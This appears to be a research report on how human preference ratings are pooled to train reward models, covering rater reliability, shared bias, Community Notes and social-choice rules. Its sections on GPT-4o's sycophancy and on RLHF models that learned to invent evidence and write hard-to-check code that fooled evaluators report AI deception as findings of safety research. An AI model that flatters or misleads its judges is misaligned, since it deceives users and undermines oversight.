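Huang and colleagues provide the most direct test with human judgements of language models. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), adds rater reliability to techniques that train a language model directly on preferred and rejected answers, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the most widely used. These techniques do not use a separate reward model, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models, although DPO's training loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss.

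Huang and colleagues used two public datasets with several judgements of each comparison. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, some of them experts in the subject. The part of HelpSteer2 that preserves disagreement has 11,824 comparisons but doesn't identify the raters, so the researchers treated each of the six judgement positions in the record as if it were a rater. If different people's judgements appear in the same position, the estimated reliability is an average over those people.

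RGPO runs the Dawid-Skene algorithm with three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It discards the ties and trains on the rest, with more weight on comparisons where reliable raters agree. With the scaling constant set to 1, the weight is

½ × (tanh(1 − H) + 1),

where H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted votes. A unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88. A three-to-two split among equally reliable raters has a weight of 0.51, so it still counts more than half as much as a unanimous vote.

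Huang and colleagues added RGPO to three training techniques, with two language models and both datasets, and measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of GPT-4 versions on automatic benchmarks. It raised 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount, and lowered four. With Llama 3 8B and MultiPref, they also removed each part of the method in turn:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
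|---|---|---|
| DPO with simple pooling | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO with full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| RGPO without the rater model | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without the agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| DPO without the comparisons raters were least sure of | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Most of the gain came from the rater model. However, the benchmarks measure general helpfulness, and Huang and colleagues do not report results for rare kinds of prompt. Estimated reliability averaged 0.65 on MultiPref, and some raters scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of these raters had judged very few comparisons, so their low scores are due more to limited data than to poor ability.

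The rater model also changed which comparisons were used. Ties rose from 12% of comparisons under simple pooling to 29% under the rater model on MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Both methods discard ties, so on MultiPref DPO with simple pooling trained on about 9,200 comparisons and RGPO on about 7,400. Part of the gain may therefore come from discarding contested comparisons rather than from labelling the remaining ones better. Removing the comparisons that raters were least sure of produced about half of the gain on Arena-Hard. A fairer test would have discarded the same number of comparisons by a simpler rule, such as dropping those with the narrowest votes.

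In unusual cases, the extra ties may well be useful comparisons rather than noise that would have confused the model, as Huang and colleagues regard them. If two raters prefer a fluent answer and two notice that it gives a dangerous dose, a tie fits the split vote, but the comparison has a right answer that a reward model needs to learn. Suppose 1% of MultiPref's comparisons, about 105, are of this kind, and the rater model labels 60% of them as ties. Only 42 remain, and their share of the training data falls from 1% to about 0.6%.

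Discarding such a comparison is still better than training on the wrong answer, which a majority vote might have produced. But a developer could instead send the ties to more raters or to experts. At Lambert's lowest price of $1 per judgement, five more judgements on each of MultiPref's 3,037 ties would cost about $15,000. Huang and colleagues do not report what the ties were about, so it is unclear whether unusual prompts were more common among them.

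### Reliable on common cases, unreliable on rare ones

All these methods assume a rater has the same error rates for all kinds of cases. A rater who does well on common comparisons therefore gets almost full weight on dangerous doses, even after missing most of them.

Other researchers let the chance of error depend on the case. Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *When Human Preferences Flip*, adapt DPO to raters whose choices flip more often in some comparisons than in others. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match what the rater values. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained by existing methods. Letting the chance of error vary would help with rare cases if a developer could predict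 where raters go wrong, such as in comparisons about medication.

Methods that assume random errors can also fail when errors depend on the case. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports that a leading method for learning from noisy preferences sometimes performed much worse when errors were correlated with certain features of simulated robot tasks. Estimating a separate reliability for each rater on each topic would address this directly, but it would leave even fewer judgements of rare cases for each estimate.

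Joint training adds another problem, because the reward model's own mistakes then affect how it judges raters. *RE-PO* (2025) uses EM to estimate rater reliability and the correctness of each label while it trains a language model, and gives less weight to labels that seem wrong. Suppose the model is 98% sure that a dangerous answer is the better one, and a rater with a reliability of 90% prefers the safe answer. By Crowd-BT's formula, the probability that the rater is right is

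(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.16.

If the method uses this probability as a weight, the vote that could have corrected the model will count for little. Two such votes from independent raters would outweigh the model's confidence and raise the probability to 0.62, but a third rater who preferred the dangerous answer would bring it back down to 0.16.

Some filters could even remove the people who know most about rare inputs. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider people who use a chat assistant and occasionally choose between two answers to their own question. These users know their subjects, but they may click carelessly, and nobody else judges the same pair. Cai and Li therefore propose taking the two answers from different models. If people in general prefer model A's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, chooses it with probability

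½ + η(μ − ½).

Careless users choose each model about half the time, while attentive users choose the better model more often. The formula requires an outside estimate of μ, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a mostly careless one with η = 0.2 and μ = 1 both choose model A 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts label a few tens of comparisons. In most of their analysis, they assume that μ is the same for all users.

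That assumption could make unusual users look inattentive. Suppose model A wins 70% of comparisons overall but only 54% in a language with few speakers. A fully attentive speaker of that language would choose A 54% of the time, and the formula would put this user's attentiveness at 0.2. A filter might then delete some of the only good judgements available in that language. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when μ varies, which would help if each group had enough comparisons.

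### Whether there is one true preference

A rater model measures reliability against a true label, so it assumes that one exists. This is reasonable when the question is whether a dose is dangerous, but on questions of taste or values, a rater with an unusual opinion looks the same as one who makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues say that their "latent true preference" is a statistical summary, not meant to impose one correct answer, but their method still trains on it and counts disagreement with it as unreliability. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenting rater's votes could override a legitimate minority view.

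Removing raters who seem unreliable can change many labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give an answer without holding a real opinion. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These changes don't show that the new verdicts are better. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) notes that genuine raters sometimes fail attention checks, and that each definition of "spammer" removes a different group of people.

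### When errors coincide

The probabilities of 0.38 and 0.96 also assume that raters' errors are independent given the true label. Suppose that 5% of safe answers look alarming, perhaps because they mention an unusual but correct dose. Each rater flags 62% of these and 2% of the other safe answers, so the overall false-alarm rate is still 5%. Raters still catch 70% of dangerous answers, independently of one another. At 1% prevalence, an answer flagged by two of three raters now has a 0.16 probability of being dangerous, down from 0.38. If all three flag it, the probability is 0.23, down from 0.97.

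A rater model that had to learn the error rates from these votes would do worse. It splits the answers into the two groups that best explain the agreement among raters, which here are answers that look alarming and answers that don't. It would therefore estimate that about 6% of answers are dangerous, that raters catch about 63% of them, and that they wrongly flag only 2% of the rest. Five out of six answers in the group it labels dangerous would be safe. More votes would make these estimates more precise without correcting them, because they already fit the votes almost perfectly. A developer would discover the mistake only by checking some answers against a source other than the raters.

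## Errors that most raters share

Suppose raters score answers for safety from 0 to 10, and each score has three parts:

score = t + b + e.

Here *t* is the score the answer deserves, and *b* is the shared bias, an error that raters make in the same direction. The last part, *e*, is the rater's individual error, which averages zero and has variance σ². The average of *n* scores is t + b + ē, where ē is the average of the individual errors. If those errors are independent, the mean squared error of the average is

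average of (b + ē)² = b² + 2b × (average of ē) + (average of ē²) = b² + σ²/n,

because ē averages zero and has variance σ²/n. More raters reduce only the second term.

In a hypothetical example, an answer that gives a dangerous dose deserves a 3, but raters share a bias of two points in its favor because it is well written. Their shared bias on ordinary answers is only 0.2 points. The standard deviation of the ratings, σ, is 2 in both cases.

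| Ratings | Squared error, ordinary answer | Squared error, dangerous dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.04 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 4.40 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 4.04 |

Bias outweighs noise once *n* exceeds σ²/b², which is 100 ratings for the ordinary answer and 1 for the dangerous one. A hundred raters would give the dangerous answer an average of about 5, and a second hundred would probably average within a few tenths of that. A developer could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy. The scores would look the same if the answer deserved a 5 and the raters had no bias, so nobody can work out *b* from the scores alone.

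Averaging also can't fully remove random errors that are correlated across raters, but these errors raise some scores and lower others, so they partly cancel over a whole training set. A bias that affects every case of the same kind does not cancel, and a reward model can learn it as if it were a preference. One such bias is the raised threshold that makes raters miss rare targets.

### Why novel cases invite shared bias

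In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, the psychologist Asher Koriat (2012) suggests how such biases arise. In his account, someone choosing between two options considers a few of the cues that come to mind and picks the option that most of them favour. People draw on much the same pool of cues. Most people's cues favour the right answer when they are asked whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but when the choice is between Canberra and Sydney for the capital of Australia, many people's cues favour Sydney, the more famous city.

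A rater who knows about medication can use that knowledge to judge a dose. Other raters have to rely on features that any answer has, such as its fluency, length and confident tone. They all see the same features, so they make similar errors, where their errors might otherwise have varied. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering.

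A habit that raters share can hide rare failures. In one pilot study, people judging computer programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program and avoided complex inputs such as very large numbers. If a program fails only on unusual inputs, ten people who all test it this way will probably all approve it.

Nobody has relevant experience in a novel situation, so raters have to rely even more on surface cues. This is an inference from how people judge in general, since neither Koriat nor Wen and colleagues compared novel cases with familiar ones.

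### User ratings and flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that may have combined to make GPT‑4o more sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says that such ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

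The tests before release didn't catch the problem. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but this trial relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal, so it had the same bias. OpenAI's automatic tests also looked good, though none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, which the much larger group of users had not noticed. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

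OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't say how much of the change came from the user ratings. These users were rating answers to their own questions, whereas hired raters usually judge answers to someone else's. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, because people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs.

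Even with unlimited comparisons, which remove the effect of noise, training can turn a fairly small bias among raters into a large one in the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model will score the agreeing answer ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, points higher. In an idealised version of RLHF, further training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where *r* is its score and β is the strength of the training. The odds of agreement therefore grow by a factor of 1.5^β. If the model originally agreed with the false belief 20% of the time, it would agree 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 5.

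Shapira and colleagues measured how common this bias is by taking factual questions and adding hints that the user believed a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. So these reward models usually favoured the truth, but a developer who looked only at the average across all prompts would overlook the many exceptions.

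Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. This method requires a reliable way to detect both the agreement and the falsehood, and it works only for a bias that somebody has already identified.

### Wrong answers that convinced evaluators

Wen and colleagues' main experiment seemed to show that RLHF teaches language models to mislead the people who judge them. They trained small models from 2023 to answer questions about long stories and solve programming problems, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

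In all three set-ups, people approved more of the answers after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In one set-up with stories, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models had learned to invent evidence or quote it selectively, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people usually tried.

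Later work casts doubt on how much of this was due to RLHF itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the reward models for the story questions were not given the stories, so these models could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The code also cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the language model had too little information to find the right answer.

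Chandna and colleagues reran one of the set-ups with complete stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They then restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone cannot explain the original result. They didn't repeat the part of the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, in which the code had also cut off about a third of the problems. They still think the general risk is real and note that training on user feedback has already caused the problem.

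The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but stronger evidence about judges who lack the information they need. A reward model that hasn't seen the story, much like a rater who knows nothing about medication, can reward little beyond how persuasive an argument is.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and statements that were true but misleading.

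### Giving confident raters more weight

If a few raters know something that the others don't, their confidence might identify them. It did in the earlier example of three raters, where the one who noticed the dangerous dose was also the surest. Koriat's experiments show when confidence fails to identify such raters.

In two of Koriat's studies, people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and said how confident they were. Koriat deliberately included many items that most people got wrong. He then matched participants into 39 pairs, without letting them talk, and took the more confident member's answer to each item. On items that most people got right, this gave 85.9% correct answers, compared with 82.5% for the better member of each pair. On items that most people got wrong, it gave only 19.9%, compared with 26.6% for the better member. Taking the less confident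 member's answer on those items would have given 31.9%.

According to Koriat, people feel confident when the cues they consider agree with one another. That agreement depends on the shared pool of cues, not on the truth. Suppose 70% of the cues in the pool favour a fluent but dangerous answer, and each rater considers five at random. About 84% of raters will then prefer the dangerous answer. Of the raters whose cues split three to two, who should feel unsure, 70% are wrong, compared with nearly 99% of those whose five cues all agree. Giving this last group more weight therefore makes the pooled label worse.

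A developer can use gold items to check whether raters' confidence predicts their accuracy. On common cases most raters are right, so confidence and accuracy will appear to go together. Only gold items that the majority tends to get wrong can show whether the relationship reverses. The answer to AISI's question about weighting raters by confidence therefore probably differs between common and rare cases.

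### The answer that is more popular than people expect

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use a different sign of knowledge. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city in the state. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they realise that many others will get it wrong. People who say yes see no reason for anyone to disagree.

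For a worked example, suppose that two thirds of people say yes if the true answer is no, and 20 out of 21 say yes if the true answer is yes. People know these two proportions, but not which of them applies. Someone who votes yes and is two-thirds sure predicts that the share of yes votes will be

2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 86%.

Someone who votes no and is five-sixths sure predicts

1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 71%.

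Because two thirds of the group vote "yes", the average prediction for the share of "yes" votes is 81%. The actual share is 67%, so "yes" is less popular than predicted and "no" wins.

Prelec and colleagues compare this with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. They suppose that two thirds of people would say yes if Columbia were the capital, but only one sixth would if it were not.

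| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence ratings are the same for both questions, but the right answers differ, so no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. The predictions provide the information needed to tell the two questions apart.

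Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items where people also gave their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

The artworks are most like a rare class, because people assume that expensive art is rare. Each person applies this assumption separately, so a vote counts it many times. For a work worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of saying that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel said so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. This is similar to the lower cutoff that helps with missed targets, but it comes from raters' predictions instead of gold items.

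At very low prevalence, though, the rule can produce many false alarms. Suppose, as before, that 40% of raters flag a dangerous dose and 5% flag a safe one, and that ten ideal raters know these rates and the prevalence. If 1% of answers are dangerous, the raters will predict that about 5% of the group will flag any given answer. One flag out of ten is 10%, which is enough to make "dangerous" surprisingly popular. The rule then catches 99% of the dangerous answers but also flags 40% of the safe ones. Enriching the queue also helps here. If 30% of its answers are dangerous, the raters predict more flags, so "dangerous" needs at least two flags to win. The rule then catches 95% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 9% of the safe ones.

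Real raters may also find the predictions hard. In the general knowledge test, which used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the items. Such predictions bring the result closer to an ordinary majority vote, and the rule made only 14% fewer errors on this test, compared with 48% fewer on state capitals. Like recalibration, the rule fails if no rater suspects that a dose is dangerous.

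Preference data can be rankings as well as single choices. Five answers can be ranked in 120 orders, too many for anyone to predict what share of raters would give each one. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore adapts the rule so that people only have to give partial rankings and predictions.

The rule seems less useful for panels of AI judges. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimated the predictions from how often language models' answers matched, and proved that the rule has no advantage over majority vote in their setting. They think this is because language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds. But their main proof assumes that the models make independent errors and do at least as well as chance, which leaves little shared bias to correct. Shi and colleagues found that errors correlated more between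 two AI models than between people and AI models, which suggests that the independence assumption is often wrong.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, requires support from people with different viewpoints. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Their ratings count as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The system, originally called Birdwatch, fits all the ratings with the formula

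rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note).

The first term, μ, is a baseline for all ratings. The rater intercept, i(rater), is higher for people who tend to rate any note as helpful. The factors f(rater) and f(note) place raters and notes on a single axis, where zero is neutral. Their product raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, i(note), is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms.

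Nobody has to specify what the axis means, because the system fits the numbers that best reproduce the ratings. In practice, the axis closely follows political ideology. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that if people with different viewpoints rate a note differently, the note gets a large factor and a small intercept. If they all rate it as helpful, it gets a high intercept and a factor near zero.

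For example, suppose 80 left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have a factor of 1. Their intercepts are all zero, and μ is 0.20.

| | Left-leaning raters' average | Right-leaning raters' average | Average of all 100 | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.45 |

A simple average would favour note A because most of the raters lean left. The formula attributes much of that support to their shared viewpoint and gives note B the higher intercept. The intercept is the score because it measures how helpful people find a note regardless of viewpoint. In the version that *Birdwatch* (2022) describes, the system showed notes with an intercept of at least 0.40, so only note B would appear on X. It labelled notes at −0.08 or lower unhelpful and gave those in between the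 status "needs more ratings".

The example leaves out a penalty that pulls all these numbers towards zero, and pulls much harder on the intercepts than on the factors. The formula therefore explains as much as it can by viewpoint before it gives a note credit for being helpful. The penalty on a note stays the same however many ratings the note gets, so it matters most when ratings are few. Suppose a note's ratings are on average 0.50 above what the other terms predict. The fitting process might then minimise n(0.50 − i)² + 5i², which gives an intercept of

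i = 0.50 × n/(n + 5).

With five ratings, the intercept is 0.25. The note needs 20 ratings to reach 0.40, even if everyone who rates it agrees.

This method removes a bias only if raters differ in it. If people on both sides overrate a note by 0.2 because it is well written, the note intercept will absorb that error. The method would also miss flattery that appeals equally to left and right. For a dangerous dose, the useful division is between people who know about medication and people who don't, and a political axis may not separate them. Even if it did, requiring agreement could hide the right answer. If 90% of nurses and 10% of other raters flag a dose, the system would attribute the flag to viewpoint. Community Notes requires agreement to avoid showing partisan notes, and it leaves out some good notes as a result.

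In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated the Community Notes algorithm and found that it suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) criticise the algorithm for giving all raters equal influence on its quality estimates after adjusting for ideology, which slows agreement and lets careless or strategic raters affect the result. They propose estimating how sensitive each rater's votes are to quality, but that again means judging a rater's reliability from a handful of rare cases, which is difficult.

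### Using community ratings to improve AI models

By October 2024, Community Notes had collected about 78.8 million ratings of 1.28 million notes. A system called Supernotes trained a scoring model on past ratings to predict whether people with different viewpoints would find a new note helpful. A language model writes many candidate notes by combining existing ones on the same post, and the scoring model picks the best. The scoring model acts as a reward model, but Supernotes uses it only to choose between finished notes, not to train the language model.

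In 2025, researchers proposed letting language models write notes alongside people. Human raters would still decide which notes to show, and the models would learn from their ratings. The researchers called this reinforcement learning from community feedback. They laid out a research agenda but did not train a model.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) then tested AI-written notes on X itself from November 2025 to January 2026. Their system used existing models, GPT-5-mini and Grok-4-fast, without training either on the ratings. It posted 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The data include 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

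| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful and shown | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Neither | 85.8% | 77.9% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Notes with fewer than 30 ratings | 58% | 36% |

Most AI notes and most human notes never reached a verdict. AI notes were at a disadvantage because the system could write one only after enough users had flagged a post, and by then people had often written their own. A shortage of ratings was only part of the reason, since 71% of AI notes and 68% of human notes with at least 30 ratings also remained undecided. Some of these may have divided raters, and others may have had moderate support from everyone without reaching the threshold.

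When Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher on average than human notes (0.21 versus 0.18). Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes as helpful more often than the human ones. This shows that AI notes can win broad approval, but Li and Bakker did not separately check whether the notes were accurate. A language model trained on these ratings could learn whatever mistakes the two political sides share.

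The system's advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker expect people to remain better at novel situations and niche topics. Notes on such topics may also attract fewer knowledgeable raters. With a fixed penalty on the intercept, a note that only five people can judge would remain undecided even if all five were right.

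## When disagreement is not error

Community Notes keeps what people with different viewpoints agree on and sets the rest aside. Most ways of pooling votes likewise treat dissent as something to outvote or correct, which is right only for some dissent. Suppose six of ten raters prefer answer A and four prefer answer B. The four may have clicked carelessly. The question may have been ambiguous, and the two groups read it differently. The four may know more than the others; for example, only they may have noticed a dangerous dose. Or all ten may agree on the question and the facts but want different things.

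A developer should discard careless votes, rewrite ambiguous questions and follow better-informed raters. But when raters disagree because they want different things, their ratings are evidence about a community's views, or an exercise of authority, in Coyne's terms, and the disagreement is part of the answer.

### Telling the causes apart

The vote count is six to four in every case, so a developer needs other evidence:

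| Cause of the split | Same question again | Question reworded or clarified | Written reasons | Group membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Answers change | Answers change | Missing or irrelevant | Little pattern |
| Ambiguous question | Answers may change | Split shrinks | People describe different questions | Possible pattern |
| Unequal knowledge | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same | Some cite a fact that others don't mention | Follows training or experience |
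| Different values | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same | Same facts, different priorities | May follow background |

Knowledge and values are the hardest causes of disagreement to separate. Nurses may flag more doses than other raters because they know more or because they are more cautious. One test is to show everyone a dosage table and ask for new ratings. If the groups then agree, the difference came from knowledge.

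Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency checks: repeating a question, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing a person's answers to related questions. Their main analysis applies the first two to existing ratings. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

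They attributed 57% of these cases to raters having no real opinion, 32% to opinions formed on the spot and 9% to failures in the rating process, such as careless reading. But they separated the two largest categories by subject matter. An unstable score for a greeting counted as no opinion, while one for a contested topic counted as an opinion formed on the spot, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the raters were thinking.

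In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, the same person's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of it.

More consistent raters tended to give higher harm ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the average towards leniency. Part of the relationship could be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore keep strict raters as well as careful ones. It is unclear whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

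Consistency checks also can't detect raters who understand "helpful" differently but apply their own meaning consistently. A rater who overlooks dangerous doses every time will pass all four checks.

### How often raters disagree, and why

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets that Huang and colleagues later used to test their rater model. They called a comparison divided if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

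They then read samples of divided comparisons and assigned causes, often more than one to each. These were the main ones:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

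Most disagreement therefore did not come from raters' mistakes. However, the researchers judged the causes themselves, and three of them who labelled the same examples agreed only moderately (about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

For rare cases, the disagreements that matter most are those that involve an error, because a dissenter may be the only person who noticed it. MultiPref has roughly 3,900 comparisons on which raters disagreed. If 14% involve an error, that is about 550, few enough for experts to check, but they are hard to find among the disagreements about length and formatting.

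An ordinary reward model gives little indication of when raters are divided, though it could show this by giving the two answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues found that the reward models they trained separated the answers about as much when raters were divided as when they agreed. They calculated how often a divided comparison had a smaller score difference than one on which raters agreed, which would be 50% by guessing. Models trained on majority labels achieved 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, and models trained on every individual vote achieved 44% and 49%.

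AI judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, a language model picked a winner in 74% of the comparisons that divided human raters and 73% of those with high agreement. When raters were divided over whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the AI judge favoured the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who asks for human ratings only when an AI judge is undecided would miss many comparisons that divide human raters.

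### Weak preferences against strong ones

A reward model that reproduces the vote split perfectly can still rank the answers badly. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 10 units. On average, B is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units more. But if each rater always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons however strongly the minority prefers B, and the reward model scores A ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, points higher.

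The result changes if raters choose noisily, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. People who prefer A by 1 unit then choose it 73% of the time, and people who prefer B by 10 units almost never choose A. A wins 44% of comparisons, so B scores higher. However, the win rate barely reflects the size of a strong preference, because raising the 10 units to 1,000 still leaves A with 44%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the hypothetical example of a company that trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' preferences. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but poorer students could lose their chance of affording college. The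 paper calls income "hidden context" because it affects people's ratings but the reward model doesn't receive it as an input.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average share of wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between random pairs, and a model that can give every answer any score. Leaving aside any penalty on large scores, the loss is lowest when, for every answer *y*,

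average over other answers z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z).

The left side is the share of wins the scores predict, and the right side is the actual share. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted share, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

With two answers, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. With more, how it ranks two answers can depend on which others are in the pool. If the pool gains an answer C that everyone considers slightly worse than B, the majority ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A.

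| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers first replace the votes on each comparison with the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win (Copeland's rule), which puts A first. Replacing the votes looks like routine data cleaning, but it can determine which group's preferred answer ranks first.

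Halpern and colleagues also discuss a way to reduce the influence of near-duplicate answers, which are common when a language model writes the answers. The method weights each answer by how different it is from the rest, so adding a paraphrase changes the scores very little. The mathematical guarantee assumes that preferences change gradually between similar answers. However, an answer that gives a safe dose and one that gives a lethal dose can differ by a single digit, so a method that measures similarity by wording could treat them as near-duplicates and push their scores together.

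### Other rules for combining preferences

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences into decisions. The theory could help them decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it.

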